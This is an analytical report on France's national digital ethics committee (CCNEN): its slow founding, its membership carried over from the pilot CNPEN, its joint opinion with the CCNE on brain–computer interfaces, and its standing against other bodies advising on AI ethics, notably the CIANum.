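| 25 February 2025 | President Macron appoints Claude Kirchner to head the CCNEN |
| 4 September 2025 | The Prime Minister appoints 18 of the 20 members |
| 12 and 19 February 2026 | The CCNEN, then the CCNE, adopts the opinion on brain–computer interfaces |
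| 23 February 2026 | The two committees issue a statement on young people and social networks |
| 7 April 2026 | The two committees publish their opinion |

### Why the appointments took so long

The CCNEN had no president for its first nine months and no other members for another six. In *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (CCNEN, 2025), published when Kirchner was its only member, the committee promised that the others would follow soon.

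The pilot announced its ninth opinion on 3 April 2024, in *Publication de l'Avis 9 du C.N.P.E.N* (CNPEN, 2024). The CCNE and CCNEN announced the next opinion, *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (CCNE and CCNEN, 2026), on 7 April 2026. The two opinions were published two years apart and adopted slightly less than two years apart.

The CCNE, which called the matter urgent at the end of 2024, gave no reason for the delay. French politics probably explains part of it. Macron dissolved the Assemblée nationale on 9 June 2024, 17 days after the decree, and three prime ministers held office before the CCNEN had members. Ministers had to propose members for seven seats, and each new government brought new ministers. Another seat belonged to the digital council, the CNNum, which the government was replacing. François Bayrou made the appointments four days before he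 lost a confidence vote.

Macron appoints the committee's president himself and was in office throughout the nine months without one, so political instability does not explain the gap. Kirchner, who had run the pilot, was also an obvious candidate. France hosted an international AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, two weeks before Macron appointed Kirchner.

Slow appointments affected the CCNE too. It held five "president's meetings" in 2023 and 2024 because it had no plenary while it waited for new members, but it at least had a president and a secretariat to keep it going.

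### What the pilot's members did in the meantime

The former members' most useful continuing work was a working group on brain–computer interfaces, which they ran with the CCNE. The CCNE's activity report dates the group to June 2024, a month after the pilot ended, while the opinion describes the work as begun with the pilot. Either way, the group worked for more than a year while one of its two parent committees had no members.

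Its rapporteurs were Catherine Tessier, the pilot's former deputy director, and Jean-Antoine Girault, a neurologist on the CCNE. *Neurotechnologies* (Girault, 2025), a set of slides from October 2025, lists 20 hearings and gives the end of that year as the target for an opinion.

Former members also kept up the pilot's public events, helping to organise a forum on digital ethics in research in Budapest in October 2024. That December, Kirchner attended a European meeting of national ethics councils in Greece as "honorary director" of the former committee.

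The main French event was a conference in Paris on 19 November 2024. The CCNE describes it as a partnership with the CCNEN, but the CCNEN had no members yet, so former members of the pilot took its place. According to the programme, *Éthique et numérique* (CCNE, 2024), Kirchner reviewed French work on digital ethics since 2010, and three former colleagues discussed what the term means. Eight of the speakers and moderators later joined the CCNEN. The final session was to present a "political vision" of digital ethics, but the programme listed its speaker as unconfirmed.

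Former members could still hold hearings and give talks, which kept the network of experts together, but they could not adopt an opinion, and ministers had no committee to send questions to. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a month before the CCNEN had members.

### Who came back

Kirchner, who headed the pilot, also heads the new committee. Six other people are on both the old list, *Les membres du CNPEN* (CCNE), and the new one, in *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (CCNEN, 2025): Raja Chatila, Éric Germain, Alexei Grinbaum, Catherine Tessier, Serena Villata and Célia Zolynski. Seven of the new committee's 21 members thus come from the pilot. Of the 26 people on the old list, 19 did not return.

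Each of the six had co-led the drafting of one of the pilot's last four opinions. Germain and Tessier were rapporteurs for the opinion on name changes, Chatila and Grinbaum for the one on generative AI, and Villata and Zolynski for the one on metaverses. The two rapporteurs for Opinion 8, on recognition technologies, did not return.

Ministers proposed five of the six former pilot members on the new committee, giving them five of the seven seats that ministers control. The CNNum's successor, the CIANum, proposed the sixth, Villata. The academies, research bodies and courts all chose newcomers. This is some evidence that the government wanted continuity, even though it was slow to arrange it.

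The new members change the committee's mix of expertise. They include three judges: Jean-Luc Sauron from the Conseil d'État, Sandrine Zientara from the Cour de cassation, and Yannick Meneceur. The committee no longer has a member of Parliament, the scientific director of Renault or a co-founder of Mozilla Europe, all of whom are on the pilot's membership list. Two other new members also sit on neighbouring bodies, Emmanuel Didier on the CCNE and Fabien Tarissan on the CNIL.

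The CCNEN also kept the pilot's offices and its support from the CCNE's staff. In a footnote to their joint opinion, the CCNE and CCNEN explain that the CCNEN's first opinion is number 10 because the government created the new committee as an extension of the pilot, whose opinions ran from 1 to 9.

Much of this continuity depends on Kirchner. He chaired CERNA, the earlier commission on research ethics, from 2018 to 2020, and served on the CCNE from 2017 to 2023. His first term at the CCNEN ends in February 2028, but he may serve a second.

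The CCNE will probably have a new president before then. The presidency proposed Hervé Chneiweiss for the post, which Delfraissy has held since 2017, in *Proposition de nomination d'Hervé Chneiweiss comme président* (Élysée, 2026), published on 4 December 2026. Chneiweiss isn't new to the subject, since he was on the programme of the 2024 conference as chair of the ethics committee at Inserm, the national medical research institute.

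### Opinion 10: brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface lets a machine respond to brain activity, for example so that a paralysed person can communicate. The joint opinion, number 150 for the CCNE and 10 for the CCNEN, also covers devices that change brain activity, such as electrical stimulators. Nearly all of these devices use digital technology, including AI that interprets brain signals.

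The committees think that current and forthcoming devices probably cannot "read thoughts" in the ordinary sense. They are more worried about what companies or employers might infer from brain data, and about devices that influence behaviour. They recommend four bans:

- invasive devices, such as implants, outside validated medical uses;
- any use by children and adolescents outside medicine and research, including at school and for leisure;
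- the use of brain data to target advertising or feed recommendation algorithms;
- devices that let brain signals trigger bets, purchases or other decisions with financial consequences.

The committees also want the law to treat all brain data as sensitive personal data, and devices to process it locally where possible. Under their proposals, employers who used brain data to hire, assess, promote or dismiss people would be committing discrimination under the criminal code. The committees also ask for procedures to protect patients with implants if the supplier goes out of business.

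The bans are a marked change from Opinion 8, in which the pilot did not recommend banning any particular use of facial recognition. The difference may be partly due to the subject. Few people use brain implants outside medicine, so a ban would disrupt little, whereas the police and many companies already had an interest in recognition software. The bans may also reflect the influence of the CCNE, which works in a field where strict legal limits are normal.

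The opinion has a clearer path into law than most of the pilot's work. The committees asked for the subject to be put on the agenda of the États généraux de la bioéthique and included in the next revision of the bioethics law, with a reassessment about every five years.

The opinion is weaker evidence of what the CCNEN can do by itself. The new committee adopted it five months after it first had members, but the committee had inherited a well-advanced project and shared the work with the CCNE.

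### The statement on young people and social networks

Both committees also issued *Les jeunes face aux réseaux sociaux numériques* (CCNE and CCNEN, 2026), a three-page statement outside the numbered series. It followed the European Commission's preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaks EU law. The committees drew on a report from France's health safety agency, ANSES, which linked social networks to anxiety, depression and poor sleep, and found that they exploit adolescents' needs.

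The committees placed responsibility "solely" on designers, not on users or their parents. They suggested that governments require protective default settings for young people and simple controls over recommendations. They extended their criticism to generative AI and "AI companions" (chatbots that people use for company) because these can also rely on personalisation and engagement.

They described a tension between protecting young people and letting them gradually become independent, but did not say whether the law should set a minimum age for social networks. The tension partly explains why the decision is hard, but describing it gives little help to a legislator who has to choose an age.

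### The roadmap and what remains of it

The CCNE's activity report for 2023–2024 includes a roadmap for the new committee. It lists these subjects for opinions:

- the courts and digital technology;
- governance by algorithms;
- the uses and regulation of social networks;
- remote work, distance education and cybersecurity;
- brain–computer interfaces.

By early December 2026 the CCNEN had completed an opinion on brain–computer interfaces and dealt briefly with social networks in the February statement. There was no sign of an opinion on the roadmap's other subjects, although the committee has three judges who could help with one on courts. It had not published an opinion mainly about AI either. The roadmap does not bind the committee, because it predates the members' appointment.

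In the same report, Kirchner named three priorities: young people, democracy in a digital society, and the environment. Of these, the CCNEN's published work covers only young people in any depth. Kirchner has continued to take part in public debate on AI. For instance, he chaired the afternoon session of a conference on AI companions, according to a programme from the Observatoire de l'IA de Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne (2026).

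The CCNEN has adopted one opinion in 15 months, and the pilot had also adopted just one 15 months after its first meeting. The two committees differ more in how much advice the government has requested. The government sent the pilot four questions within five months of its first meeting, but there is no public record of a minister sending one to the CCNEN.

The CCNEN issued both of its texts jointly with the CCNE, and both also concern health. It has yet to publish an opinion on a digital question outside health.

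### Other sources of advice

Several other bodies were advising on the ethics of AI during the interruption or soon after it. The data protection authority, the CNIL, has had a legal duty to lead reflection on the ethics of digital technology since 2016, before the pilot began, and this duty continued after the pilot ended. In *Évènement air 2026* (CNIL, 2026), it invited the public to a debate on 16 November 2026 about political messaging and foreign interference in elections, a subject close to Kirchner's priority of democracy.

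Chatila chairs the education ministry's own ethics committee for data and digital technology in schools, according to *Biographies des membres du Comité d'éthique* (Comité d'éthique sur les données et les usages numériques dans l'éducation, 2026). Christine Froidevaux, another former member of the pilot, also belongs to it. The ministry therefore gained some of the pilot's expertise independently of the CCNEN.

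France's human rights commission, the CNCDH (2026), adopted an opinion in June on the design of digital services. It wants regulation to prevent harm by controlling how companies build these services, as well as how they moderate content. It also criticises companies for making AI systems seem human, which it says can encourage addictive behaviour.

The CIANum is the CCNEN's closest competitor for the government's attention. The government installed it in 2025 to replace the CNNum. The Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique, which works on public service reform, describes it as an independent body that advises the government on AI and digital policy and helps define France's positions abroad.

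On 20 February 2026 the minister for AI and digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, asked the CIANum to set up a commission on generative AI and people's vulnerabilities. *Protéger sans empêcher* says that she wanted the commission to continue Macron's discussion of digital technology and democracy, and to focus particularly on protecting minors. Both subjects are among Kirchner's three priorities. By then, the CCNEN had had members for five months and had just adopted its first opinion.

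The commission had nine members and held 55 hearings. It handed its report to Macron on 10 November 2026, according to *Rapport de la commission « IA générative et vulnérabilités »*, an article by the bioethics advocacy site Gènéthique (2026). The commission warned that people are delegating more of their thinking to AI, that they may become emotionally dependent on chatbots, and that generative AI makes sexual deepfakes cheap to produce. It also reported that 16% of French people had used generative AI to refine their choice in the last municipal elections.

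Its 18 recommendations start from the principle that users and their families should not bear the burden of protection, as the CCNE and CCNEN had argued in February. *IA : tous vulnérables* (CNRS) highlights the commission's call to remove emotional bias from these systems.

These bodies share members, so their agreement is not fully independent. Villata was one of the commission's three chairs and Zolynski was a member, and both sit on the CCNEN. Zolynski also appears on the pilot's old list as a member of the CNCDH. Shared members carry knowledge from one body to another, but a minister who consults several of the bodies may hear from some of the same people.

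### Does the government now send AI questions elsewhere?

In February 2023, the minister for digital affairs asked the pilot committee for advice on generative AI, and it produced Opinion 7. Three years later, his successor took a similar subject to the CIANum instead of the CCNEN, the committee that had replaced the pilot. The CCNEN would have been a natural choice for a follow-up, since the pilot had already discussed chatbots that seem human, manipulation, and the effects on children's cognitive development.

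This one referral may not mean much. The commission went beyond ethics to examine business models and the legal framework, which suits a body that advises on policy. Two of the commission's chairs were professors of psychiatry, a specialism that the CCNEN's published membership does not include. The CCNEN can also take up AI on its own initiative.

Resources may have mattered too. The commission's report lists five CIANum staff, including its director and two rapporteurs, while the CCNEN relies on the CCNE for support. A minister who wants dozens of hearings and a report within nine months has a practical reason to choose the CIANum, and may keep choosing it unless the CCNEN gets more staff.
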